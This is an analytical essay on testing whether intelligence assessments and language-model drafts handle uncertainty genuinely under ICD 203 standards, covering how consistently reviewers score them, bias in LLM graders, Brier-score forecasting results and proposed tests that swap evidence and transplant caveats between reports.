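None of these experiments tested an analysis of alternatives, but a reader can check some of the connections in the text, such as whether the probabilities are consistent. Suppose a draft on the border town puts the probability that the army is preparing only for its exercise at 95%, then calls an attack under cover of the exercise "plausible". The alternatives then share the remaining 5%. If a show of force to frighten the neighbouring country is as probable as an attack, each gets at most 2.5%, which is "almost no chance" on ODNI's scale. A reader who takes "plausible" to mean one chance in four would find the draft contradictory.

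Either number could be wrong. The writer may think an attack is more likely than 95% allows, or may have called the alternative "plausible" only because the instructions required one. A very improbable alternative can still deserve a paragraph, because ODNI wants analysts to consider improbable, high-impact events. In that case, the draft should put the chance of an attack at 2% or 3% and explain the consequences of being surprised by one.

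The arithmetic works only if the hypotheses exclude each other. "The army is preparing for its exercise" is compatible with an attack during the exercise, so an attack could still be likely even if that statement has a 95% probability. A 95% probability that the army is preparing only for its exercise would limit the probability of an attack to 5%. A reviewer should check which claim the probability refers to before objecting.

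Indicators should be more likely under one hypothesis than another. Suppose the analyst starts with a 5% chance of an attack. More fuel trucks would barely change her estimate if she expected them 90% of the time under either hypothesis. Field hospitals would change it much more if she expected them 60% of the time before an attack but only 10% of the time before an exercise. Their arrival would multiply the odds by six, from 5:95 to 30:95, and raise the probability of an attack to 24%. A list that contains only indicators like the fuel trucks looks useful but cannot change the judgement.

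Deleting a passage from a finished assessment shows whether it is useful to the reader. Cutting "other explanations remain possible" from the short border-town assessment loses nothing, but cutting the paragraph on an attack under cover of the exercise from the longer one removes the signs that a reader should watch for. Neither cut would change the likelihood, because the writer has already chosen it. To learn whether the alternative influenced the judgement, someone has to run the model again without asking it to consider alternatives and compare the likelihoods.

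A model also needs to be able to form a hypothesis from scattered reports, and older models did this badly in the closest experiment to intelligence work. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and four other model families or versions on three fictional sets of 41 to 111 field reports used to train analysts, in which reports about a plot are mixed with irrelevant ones. The models tended to summarise the reports instead of working out the plot, and their reasoning stayed superficial even with a system for storing and linking evidence. These models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

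### McMahon's criteria

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) proposes criteria for testing whether an AI tool meets the third and fourth of the nine tradecraft standards. The third covers separating information from assumptions and judgements, and the fourth covers alternatives. Gerald McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst then on a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center, chose these two because they seemed easiest to test with a simple tool and a sample data set. He reported no test results.

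His running example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy who drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. A tool that wrote only that the man drove "evasively" would replace the facts with an interpretation. The last column below gives an estimate of whether formulaic text could pass.

| What the tool must do | Could formulaic text pass? |
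|---|---|
| Cite documents so that the analyst can check and recreate the finding | Yes, since a correct citation can be an afterthought |
| Mark what it has taken word for word | Yes, by accurate copying |
| Report facts without labels such as "evasively" | Yes, by listing what is in the file |
| Explain, with a source, why the facts fit a label | Often, because a stock definition of counter-surveillance would suit many cases |
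| Keep its assumptions consistent, and change them when new information undercuts them | No, once someone adds the new information |
| Follow the requested format | Yes |
| Give a judgement that is plausible and fits the evidence | Often, as "unlikely" fits most border towns |
| Give an alternative that is plausible and meets the criteria above | Often, as "this may be an exercise" is rarely absurd |
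| Explain why the alternative is less persuasive, and where it is weak | Only if the reviewer accepts "less evidence supports it" |

The criterion on changing assumptions is the hardest to meet with formulaic wording, and it is the only one on the list that a reviewer cannot judge from a single draft. In McMahon's example, a further surveillance report shows that the driver was not the suspect, and the tool should then revise its findings. This is effectively an evidence-swap test.

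McMahon left out the indicators that both standards call for, to keep his criteria simple. The omission is unfortunate because an indicator commits the writer to saying which evidence would change the judgement, and a reviewer could then supply that evidence.

### A section written afterwards can still help

One reply is that readers need good reasons, and it doesn't matter when the writer found them. A judge may reach a view of a case and write the reasons later, and an appeal court can still examine them. A correct citation lets the reader open the report and decide whether it supports the claim. If a descriptor shows that the human source heard about the orders from a cousin, a minister can discount the report even if the model did not. ODNI says its sourcing rules are meant to inform readers, and a post-rationalised citation can do that as long as it is correct.

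The reply is sound but incomplete, because agencies also use citations to correct mistakes. If the agency learns a month later that the cousin was lying, it will search for every product that cites the human source and review those judgements. If a model relied on him but cited the intercept instead, the search will miss that product. If the model cited him as an afterthought, analysts will waste time reviewing a judgement that never depended on him. Such citations can also mislead readers who treat five citations as five independent supports.

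Writing the section late can also improve the judgement if the writer can go back and change it, as an analyst could if describing her source led her to the cousin. A model that drafts in one pass cannot revise its opening line, but a user can ask it to reread the caveats and alternatives and then restate the likelihood. If the model still keeps an overconfident judgement beside its own list of reasons for doubt, as Sonnet 4.5 did in the message thread, the reader at least has the reasons and can disagree with the conclusion.

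## Can reviewers, automated graders or readers see the difference?

A caveat unconnected to the judgement does less harm if an official reviewer, checking software or the decision-maker who reads the product catches it in time. Researchers have tested people and software on parts of this task, mostly with students, invented problems and general-knowledge questions.

### How consistently people apply the standards

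ODNI's reviewers score finished products on the Rating Scale for Evaluating Analytic Tradecraft Standards. For most of the nine standards, they rate a product poor, fair, good or excellent. For accuracy, they mark its judgements as unclear, conditioned or unconditioned, so the scale seems to record how plainly the analysts committed themselves, not whether they were right. Two evaluators review each product independently and discuss their ratings, and a third checks the result.

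Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, found three assumptions behind the belief that ICD 203 improves analysis:

- Different people can apply the standards consistently.
- Products that score well show good reasoning.
- Good reasoning leads to accurate judgements.

They knew of no earlier experiment on the standards, which were by then eleven years old. Surface compliance mainly threatens the assumption about reasoning, because a stock caveat might earn marks without any reasoning behind it. But scoring has to be consistent first, because a score that depends on who gives it is weak evidence about the product.

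Marcoci and colleagues used reports on invented problems that came with all the information needed to solve them. The reports came from an online platform that their project was building for the intelligence agencies' research arm. Experienced project members had tested the platform and rated one another's reports from 0 to 100, and the average rating served as the expert view.

In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students spent about half an hour reading a version of the form with eight of the nine standards. The researchers dropped the standard on changed judgements because there were no earlier products to compare. The students then scored 27 reports, with three students scoring each one. The second experiment used 36 new students and 13 of the same reports. Before scoring, the students spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on ratings for a practice report.

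The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than disagreement between the raters. They counted an ICC below 0.40 as poor and one above 0.60 as good.

| | Without practice | After 45 minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (ICC) | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Correlation with the expert view | 0.29 | 0.61 |
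| Average gap between two raters, out of 24 points | 5.4 | 4.1 |

Marcoci and colleagues call this a cautiously optimistic picture, but the improvement may be partly due to the study's design. They chose the 13 reports because raters had disagreed most about them, and extreme results tend to be less extreme when measured again. The students who scored a given report had also practised together, so they may have agreed on a reading of the form that other groups would not share. The margin of error on the agreement figure of 0.61 includes zero.

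After practice, the students agreed more about uncertainty, alternatives, implications and visuals. They still disagreed substantially about the description of sources, the accuracy of judgements and the logic of the argument. This may be because practice taught them to look for the same visible signs, such as a paragraph on alternatives, but the experiment can't confirm this.

The same project then ran a larger test, in which 15 people with experience of marking essays trained for two hours and scored 64 reports each over four days. A single rater's ICC was 0.37, which is poor, but pooling helped a great deal. If one rater's ICC is ρ, the average score of *k* raters should have an ICC of

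kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

| Raters pooled | ICC from the formula | ICC in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Pooling works because one rater's harshness cancels another's leniency. This supports ODNI's practice of using three people and suggests that nobody should rely on a lone reviewer's score. But averaging can't cancel a mistake that all the raters make. If all 15 gave credit for the heading "Alternatives" without reading the text under it, the average would contain the whole error, and the ICC would count it as agreement.

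The raters' comments give some reason to doubt that reviewers can see the difference. Several described the form as a box-ticking exercise. One felt it rewarded headings even when the writer had separated facts from judgements badly, and another recalled a report that scored highly without answering the question. A third complained that a writer who stated a probability with no explanation got "fair", while one who explained it wrongly lost marks. If reviewers generally score this way, an analyst is safer writing only "low confidence" than trying to explain it.

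These are impressions, and neither test compared versions of a report that differed only in whether the caveats were specific or boilerplate, so they don't show how often a reviewer would notice the difference.

### Problems built into the form

Members of the project also criticised the form's design. One objection is that although the form doesn't tell reviewers to add up the ratings, managers like a single number, and adding them up treats every standard as equally important. With eight standards worth up to three points each, a report rated excellent on everything except its logic, which is rated poor, would get 21 out of 24.

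Marcoci and colleagues tried a stricter method in which a report needs minimum ratings to reach each of five levels. To rise above the bottom level, it must be at least "good" on uncertainty and on alternatives. That stops good visuals from making up for a missing analysis of alternatives. But a report with "poor" visuals also stays at the bottom. The students also agreed less with each other under this method, with an ICC of about zero before practice and 0.49 after.

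Some standards also combine several things, so a reviewer has only one rating for a product that describes its sources carefully but ignores its methods. Other standards overlap, since a good argument for the best explanation must also address rival explanations.

The objection most relevant to boilerplate is that careful reviewing takes effort. To judge whether the border-town assessment handles alternatives properly, a reviewer has to work out for herself that the army might use its exercise as cover for an attack. That may take as long as the analyst spent writing the paragraph on alternatives, so a tired reviewer has a strong incentive to check only that the paragraph is there. The form's 26 pages of guidance are probably too few for a novice, and they slow down an expert who could spot the main fault quickly.

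One suggested remedy is to start each product at full marks and deduct points for specific faults. This would help reviewers find boilerplate, because they could underline each sentence that would fit any other product. Underlining "other explanations remain possible" takes a few seconds, much less time than rating a whole analysis of alternatives. But they would still miss a caveat that is specific but had no effect on the judgement.

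### Do prescribed techniques make analysts more accurate?

ICD 203 requires analysts to use reasoning techniques that reveal and reduce bias, and agencies teach a set of structured analytic techniques for this purpose. In one well-known technique, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, the analyst makes a table with the hypotheses along the top and the evidence down the side. She marks whether each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

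There is little evidence that such techniques improve judgement. According to Marcoci and colleagues, a 2017 review by Coulthart of 12 core techniques found studies of only six, credible research on three, and consistent evidence of success for one. These figures reflect a lack of research and don't show that the other techniques fail.

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock argued in 2018 that the theory behind the techniques is also weak. A technique that corrects one bias may cause the opposite one. Suppose an analyst puts the probability of a threat at 95% when the evidence supports 80%. If she has to list three alternatives to every judgement, she may drop to 65% and understate the threat by as much as she had overstated it.

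Their other argument is that breaking a judgement into steps adds a chance of error at each step. Suppose the army will take the border town only if it wants the town, gets its bridging equipment in time and receives the order, and that each step has a 67% chance given the ones before. The chance of all three is 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67, or 30%. If the analyst puts each step ten points too high, she gets 46%, which is "roughly even chance" on ODNI's scale. If she puts each ten points too low, she gets 19%, or "very unlikely". The argument is strongest when the errors all go the same way, since random errors partly cancel. The analyst's direct guess might also have been further out.

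Supporters of the techniques can reply that, whether or not they improve accuracy, they are usually defined as a way to lay out an analyst's thinking so that colleagues can share and criticise it. In a table for the border town, the fuel trucks and the intercept fit both an exercise and an attack, and only the human source's report counts against the exercise. A colleague could see at once that the case for an attack rests on the weakest source, which is useful even if the analyst's probability is no better. But an analyst or a model could fill in the table after choosing the answer, and it would look just as thorough.

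Better scores can't settle the question, because scores would rise if analysts reasoned better and also if they learned what reviewers look for. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the first version of the standards, said that data on thousands of products showed analysis improving overall. Marcoci and colleagues ask in what sense it was better, and quote Tetlock and Mellers, who say that the intelligence agencies have placed "a massive institutional bet" on accuracy following from compliance with process standards. To tell better reasoning from learning what reviewers look for, someone would have to compare the scores with what later happened, a test that Marcoci and colleagues left for later work.

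### A scorecard for AI systems

Officials have also applied the nine standards to AI. In *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021), Blasch, Sung and Nguyen proposed MAST, a checklist that rates a system from 0 to 3 on each standard. The three worked for an Air Force research office, the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Intelligence Agency. They scored three applications, but only as illustrations.

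A tool that summarises documents would score well on separating information from judgement if it showed how many reports it had used, linked to them, and came with documentation of its developers' assumptions. It would score badly on alternatives if it gave a single summary when the material was noisy or thin. The scorecard therefore mostly rates what a system can do and how well its makers document it. A tool with a panel for alternatives could earn the marks for alternatives even if the panel showed much the same sentence every day.

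Two groups of experiments tested whether people trust systems with high ratings. In *PADTHAI-MM* (2024), designers made mock-ups of READIT, a proposed tool to help analysts monitor social media. Forty-three people recruited online watched a walk-through of either a version with many MAST features or a basic one. The fuller version got higher ratings on eight of the nine standards and higher trust. Nobody had used the tool, because it did not yet exist. The designers then decided it was not feasible as a working prototype, partly because they lacked suitable data, and redesigned it.

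Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested working systems with professionals. They had 146 airport security officers use Facewise, a face-matching tool, to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Another 23 participants, intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security, had about an hour to use a new version of READIT to find a terrorist threat in documents about a fictional city, some of them misleading. Each analyst wrote a 250-word report, which four researchers compared with the known answer. In each group, half used a version of the tool with many MAST features and half used a basic version.

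| | Version with many MAST features | Basic version | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Facewise:** MAST rating (9–36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | Yes |
| Trust (1–7) | 4.62 | 4.18 | Yes |
| Perceived risk | 2.67 | 3.10 | Yes |
| Accuracy | 77% | 75% | No |
| **READIT:** MAST rating (9–36) | 27.8 | 19.9 | Yes |
| Trust (1–7) | 5.11 | 4.42 | No |
| Perceived risk | 2.55 | 3.33 | Borderline |
| Report score | 2.82 | 3.33 | No |

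The features made people rate the systems higher and see them as less risky to use. Their effect on trust was less clear. A second trust questionnaire showed no significant overall difference for either system, although the analysts rated the fuller READIT higher on one part of it, about the system's purpose.

Neither group performed significantly better with the fuller version. The READIT test was too small to be very informative. The averages and spreads that Salehi and colleagues report are consistent with anything from about two points worse to one point better. The Facewise result is more informative, since it is consistent with a gain of at most about four or five percentage points.

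The high ratings also need some caution because participants read a description of the relevant feature, or a statement that the system lacked it, beside each question and may partly have been rating that description. Salehi and colleagues reply to a related charge of circularity that a useful first step is to check whether users, and not only the designers, see the intended difference. That is a reasonable test of the features, but it doesn't show that they helped users recognize when to doubt the system. The version of the study published the following year in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the link between MAST and appropriate trust "remains an open question".

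READIT's summaries came from an older kind of language model, and the researchers improved them by hand. A current model writes far more fluently, which could make users trust it more or make the panels and links matter less.

### How hedging words affect a model grader

The experiments so far used human raters, but agencies want software to do some of the checking. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports tests of five models as graders of other models' answers. In the main test, a grader saw a general-knowledge question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and marked the model's answer correct or incorrect. The researchers had GPT-4o add phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to the models' answers, and people checked the results. These phrases don't change whether an answer is right, so a good grader should give the same mark with or without them.

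| Grader | Accepted correct answers in plain wording | Accepted the same answers with doubt added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

GPT-4 wrote these answers, and people judged them correct. GPT-4o also rejected more wrong answers when they contained doubt (88.6%, up from 82.1%), but only because it marked down hedged answers whether they were right or wrong. Phrases that added certainty did less damage than phrases that added doubt.

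In another test, the graders chose between a right and a wrong answer. When only the right one expressed doubt, Llama 3 8B chose it 46.8% of the time, down from 77.0% and slightly below chance. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 93.3% to 88.3%. The researchers also had Llama 3 70B compare GPT-4o's answers with those of the weaker GPT-3.5. It preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% when GPT-4o's answers contained hedges. Better prompts reduced the problem but did not remove it.

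A grader might have a reason to mark down "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but…", because it sounds like a refusal. The nine human judges did not read it that way. They were split into groups by wording, and were right 87.3% of the time with plain wording, 87.3% with confident wording and 87.0% with doubtful wording.

All five graders date from 2024 or earlier, and larger models were generally steadier, so current ones may do better. The task also differs from checking tradecraft, since hedges were irrelevant in these tests, whereas ICD 203 requires analysts to express uncertainty. A grader looking for such expressions might reward a hedge as superficially as these graders punished it. The researchers did not test this, but it would fit Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, in which the weak grader accepted a claim without the reason that the rubric also required.

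Features of wording and layout other than hedging can also mislead a model grader. The paper cites work by Chen and others showing that graders favour attractive presentation whatever the content, and by Zheng and others suggesting that models may rate their own output more highly. Analytic products have headings, endnotes and a consistent style, and a model grader could easily take these as signs of quality.

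### A tool that compares drafts with the standards

The CIA's planned drafting assistants would make this kind of comparison. Software should do the mechanical parts well, such as finding a confidence level in the same sentence as a likelihood term, a mixture of the two official sets of terms, or a claim with no endnote. Human reviewers would be glad to stop doing these checks.

Checking whether a caveat fits its evidence is much harder, and impossible if the tool sees only the draft. In the border-town case, the tool would need the image file to check the caveat about dated information. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* treats verifying a language model's compliance with ICD 203 as an unsolved problem. The US Air Force intelligence unit that raises the problem in the paper worries about made-up sources and different outputs from identical inputs,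 among other things.

A tool that often passes drafts on form alone could also make reviewers too confident. Suppose that 80 of 100 drafts contain a real analysis of alternatives and 20 a formulaic one. The tool passes 95% of the real ones and 80% of the formulaic ones, which is 76 and 16 drafts. A pass then raises the chance that the analysis is real from 80% to only 83%. If the writers of the eight failed drafts add wording until those drafts pass too, the chance is 80% again, the same as without the tool. If the reviewer spends less time on drafts that have passed, the tool has made the review worse.

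Pooling scores helps less with automated graders than with human ones. An agency could run the same grader 15 times and get nearly the same score every time, but the runs would share whatever bias the model has. Using different models would be better, though they could still share errors. In the test of hedged answers, four of the five models made the same kind of mistake. If the model that wrote the draft also grades it, any preference for its own style would bias the score too.

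An agency could test its automated grader by giving it drafts in which people have replaced specific caveats with stock ones. If the scores hardly change, a high score is not evidence that a draft's caveats are sound. The agency could give the same drafts to its human reviewers, who may not do much better.

### What readers do with a caveat

The human judges in the hedging experiment ignored the added doubt, but they had the right answer in front of them. A decision-maker reading an assessment doesn't, so the wording is part of her evidence. If an analyst writes "likely" about two reports and one is much better supported than the other, the decision-maker can learn this only from the caveats.

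Facewise partially tests how displays of uncertainty affect users. The fuller version showed the algorithm's certainty about each pair of photographs, from 0% to 100%, and warned officers when uncertainty was too high. The basic version gave only "same" or "different". Officers with the fuller version spent about two seconds longer on each pair and felt less at risk, but were not significantly more accurate.

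The officers' accuracy was also close to the algorithm's. Half of the pairs were easy and half were hard, and the algorithm was right on more than 95% of the easy ones and about 60% of the hard ones, or about 78% overall. The officers reached 77% with the fuller version and 75% with the basic one. On average, they added little to the algorithm's decisions, even when the screen showed how far to trust it. They may have caught some of its errors and made others of their own, but the averages don't show which officers followed the algorithm on which pairs.

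The experiment changed several features at once, including a warning about expired documents and details of the training data, so it can't isolate the effect of the certainty score. The score was also a real measurement, and Salehi and colleagues did not test empty caveats. If signs of candour make a system feel less risky, stock caveats might reassure readers in the same way without telling them which claims to doubt. Zhou and others (2024), cited in the paper on model graders, studied more directly how models' expressions of certainty influence users' trust.

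Readers can also respond too strongly. Salehi and colleagues cite research showing that people often follow an automated recommendation despite clear signs that it is wrong, but reject later advice once they have seen the system make a mistake. A minister who discovers that a tool puts the same warning in every product might stop reading all its warnings, including those specific to a particular product.

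Even a specific and accurate warning may make no difference if the decision has already been taken. Marcoci and colleagues recount the case of the source code-named Curve Ball, who was the most important source for the claim that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons. The only US intelligence official who had met him raised doubts about his credibility with the CIA. The deputy chief of the agency's Iraq task force replied that the war would happen whatever Curve Ball had said, but added that if the official honestly had reservations, "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning". Such a warning could have been a model source descriptor, and a reviewer would have had no reason to mark it down.

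## Which tests show that uncertainty is really being handled?

One finished product seldom shows whether its writer weighed the evidence. An agency can learn more by testing the writer, whether a person or a model, in four ways that each catch faults the others miss. It can score past judgements against what happened. It can change one fact in a file and compare the drafts. It can ask someone who doesn't know the work to match a caveat to its file. It can also add evidence that one of the writer's own warning signs has appeared, and see how the writer responds.

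### Scoring judgements against events

The tester collects judgements whose outcomes are known and turns each likelihood term into a probability, for example by taking the middle of its band. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] ÷ n

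Lower is better, and a writer who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability measures calibration. The tester groups the judgements by stated probability and averages the squared gap between that probability and the share of the group's events that happened. Zero is perfect.
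- Resolution measures how far the groups differ from each other. It is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, and higher is better.
- Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus itself. It depends on the events and not on the writer.

Suppose a writer makes 100 judgements, half about events that happen 90% of the time and half about events that happen 30% of the time. Then 60 of the 100 events happen, and uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

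| What the writer says | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% for the first kind, 30% for the second | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 100% for the first kind, 0% for the second | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 30% for the first kind, 90% for the second | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The writer who says "likely" about everything is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the events happen, but a minister can't tell which ones will. The overconfident writer in the third row is more useful because a colleague who knows her record can read her "certain" as 90%, whereas nobody can use a constant 60% to tell the two kinds of event apart. The writer in the last row has everything backwards but has the same resolution as the writer in the second, so a tester should never report resolution alone.

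Using the official likelihood terms instead of exact probabilities barely worsens a good writer's score here. If she writes "very likely" and "unlikely" and the tester scores them at the middle of their bands, 87.5% and 32.5%, her Brier score rises from 0.150 to 0.151.

To run the test on a model, the agency should set the questions, the cut-off date for evidence and how probability terms convert to numbers before anyone looks at the outcomes. It should ask every question both with and without the file, because a model can score well on general knowledge alone. Only the difference between the two scores shows what the file contributed.

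Small samples inflate a writer's resolution score. Someone who chose at random among the seven official terms for 100 judgements would still score about 0.014 on average, because the predicted events would happen more often under some terms than others by luck.

A good score means that the judgements are informative about events. It doesn't measure the caveats and alternatives around them, and the writer may not have done the analysis. A program that copied the odds from a betting site would score well without reading any reports.

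### How models score

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, split the score this way. They gave six models only the text of 3,000 settled yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. On events from after the models' training data, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always giving the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.216.

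| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, events after training | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |
| Claude Opus, earlier events | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
| GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, success rates on computer-security tests | 0.006 | 0.040 | 0.163 | 0.129 |

The last row comes from *Scalable Delphi* (2026). In all three rows the probabilities are fairly well calibrated but only modestly distinguish events that happened from those that didn't. A perfect forecaster's resolution would equal the uncertainty, and Opus reached about 16% of that on the newer events. The four Claude models also tended to miss on the same questions, with an average correlation between their errors of 0.75, which Li and colleagues attribute to similar hedged predictions. Such predictions are not far from the blanket "likely", but these models had no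 evidence to read, so the result describes how models forecast before they see any.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on 287 questions as they stood on 1 July 2026, with and without search tools limited to material published before that date. All eight did better with the tools, and GPT-6 Astra's Brier score improved from about 0.21 to 0.17. On 54 questions that also had a Polymarket price, six models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 above it on a 100-point version of the score. They had not copied the price, because the tools blocked betting sites.

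Calibration differed more than accuracy. Wang and colleagues sorted the forecasts into ten bands and averaged the gap between the stated probability and how often the events happened. The gap was about 6 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Claude Opus 5.5, although their overall scores were close. Opus 5.5 also read less than one page per question on average and gained less from searching than most of the other models.

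On 76 of the 287 questions, the models' average score was worse than always answering 50%, both with and without evidence. In geopolitics, searching helped little or did harm on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that news coverage of open crises consists largely of commentary and competing predictions. An agency's file also contains intercepts and images, so its models might gain more, but the result is a reason not to assume that more reporting means a better judgement.

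Live competitions are also close. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance, though four of the professionals finished ahead of every bot. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the gap between the teams was 20 points. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in another Metaculus contest, which ended in September 2026.

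Whether AI has caught up with superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, is in dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the two in a continuing test called ForecastBench. In July 2026 its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' work, but the institute lists the same caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

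A second objection is more directly about whether the systems analyse anything. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price with each market question. In a forum post, Dominus (2026) calculated that most forecasters (442) would have scored better by copying that price, and that none reliably beat it after he corrected for running 527 tests.

In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the best model working alone had a Brier score 25% worse than a calibrated external forecast on 4,974 questions, though combining models with the external forecast improved on that forecast by about 3%. Resolution and calibration seem to improve together. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) compared five combinations of models, and the stronger ones tended to be better at both.

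So when they can search, the best current systems do much better than calling everything "likely". The forecasting results give little support to the suspicion that a model with empty caveats must also have empty judgement, but none of these contests scored the caveats.

### The human baseline

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) presents the largest public record of how officials judge probabilities. It contains 63,130 assessments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were attending four defence colleges. Each survey asked for the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as the statement that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A smaller number of questions asked for forecasts.

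The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they rated at 90% were true 57% of the time, and statements they rated at 10% were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.25, the score they would have gotten by answering 50% every time. Some of them used words based on the intelligence community's list and did no better. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time.

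This is nearly the opposite fault to the blanket "likely". The officials could tell more probable statements from less probable ones, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit. Suppose an official rated half of her statements at 90% and half at 10%, and, in line with the averages above, 57% of the first group and 32% of the second were true. Her score would be 0.31. If she had given 57% and 32% instead, it would have been 0.23.

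Friedman also gave some officials about a page on how overconfident earlier groups had been, which they read in about two minutes. They averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for the others, and 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. Such caution improves calibration, but it does not help anyone tell which statements are true. A model that learns to hedge more would improve in the same limited way.

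A further experiment showed that the wording of a question affects estimates. Half of the officials estimated the chance that one armed group had killed more civilians than another, and half estimated the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110%. A tester can easily run the same check on a model by asking for the chance that an army will take a town and, in a separate run, the chance that it will not.

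These figures don't show that models beat analysts. The officials answered quickly, without a file, and most of them were not intelligence analysts writing a coordinated product. Their questions also differed from the models', and a Brier score depends heavily on how hard the questions are. A fair comparison would require giving both groups the same file and questions.

### Changing one fact

An evidence swap doesn't require knowing how events turned out, so an agency can run it on an invented case such as the border town. The agency prepares one file in which the satellite image is three weeks old and another in which it is from yesterday, and keeps the model version, instructions and settings the same.

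1. She writes down which elements ought to change and which ought to stay, as in the earlier table on the border town.
2. She collects 100 pairs of drafts, one from each file.
3. She collects 100 more pairs in which both drafts come from the original file. These unchanged reruns are the control.
4. She shuffles all 200 pairs and asks readers to mark, element by element, whether the meaning differs and whether it differs in the expected way.

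The control is essential because a model's drafts vary anyway. Suppose readers find that the caveat about the image differs in 30 of the 100 swapped pairs. That looks like a model that responds to the evidence nearly a third of the time, but if the caveat also differs in 22 of the reruns, the gap is only 8 points. The standard error of that gap is

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100 + 0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.062

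or about 6 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly −4 to 20. The experiment has shown nothing, either that the caveat depends on the date or that it does not.

With 1,000 pairs of each kind and the same rates, the interval would be about 4 to 12 points. That would be evidence that the caveat depends on the date, but the model would still be failing, since an accurate caveat about an image's age should change nearly every time the date does. If the caveat changed in 90 of 100 swapped pairs, 100 pairs of each kind would be enough, because the interval would run from 58 to 78 points.

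Step 1 stops the tester from crediting a model just because its draft changed. A draft that replaces "the image is three weeks old" with "the image may be a deception" has changed its meaning without responding to the date. Step 1 also keeps her from marking a model down when a small change to the file leaves its likelihood term unchanged. To test whether the judgement depends on the file, she needs a bigger change, such as replacing the man who heard about the orders from his cousin with an officer who read them.

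The closest published experiment is by Zhang and colleagues, who swapped two sources' track records, but they measured which report the model believed, not how it worded a caveat. Wang and colleagues' records of what the models read suggest also varying the kind of source. In one of their cases, several models gave more weight to a specific launch date relayed on social media than to a newer official statement. A tester could put the same sentence in the file twice, once from a ministry and once from an anonymous account, and see whether the draft treats them differently.

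A pass shows that one element depends on one fact. It does not show that the size of the change was right, or that the output would respond to facts the tester did not change. The tester should therefore vary the source's access, the number of independent reports and the possibility of deception as well as the date.

### Matching caveats to files

An editor could move a stock caveat from one report to another without anyone noticing. The caveat transplant tests for such caveats by having a reader who does not know where a caveat came from try to match it to its original report.

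The files in a matching test should share a subject and differ only in the quality of the evidence. If they covered unrelated subjects, a model could write "reporting on the fuel trucks is limited and of varying reliability", and any reader would match it to the file with the trucks, even though the sentence is only a template with a noun inserted. The tester can prepare four versions of the border-town file, combining an old or a new image with an unreliable or a reliable human source. The model writes 25 assessments from each. The tester cuts out the sentences on sources and uncertainty, shuffles the 100 extracts and gives them to a reader, who tries to match each one to its file.

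| What the caveats depend on | Share the reader should match correctly |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 25% |
| The age of the image only | 50% |
| Both facts | Nearly all |

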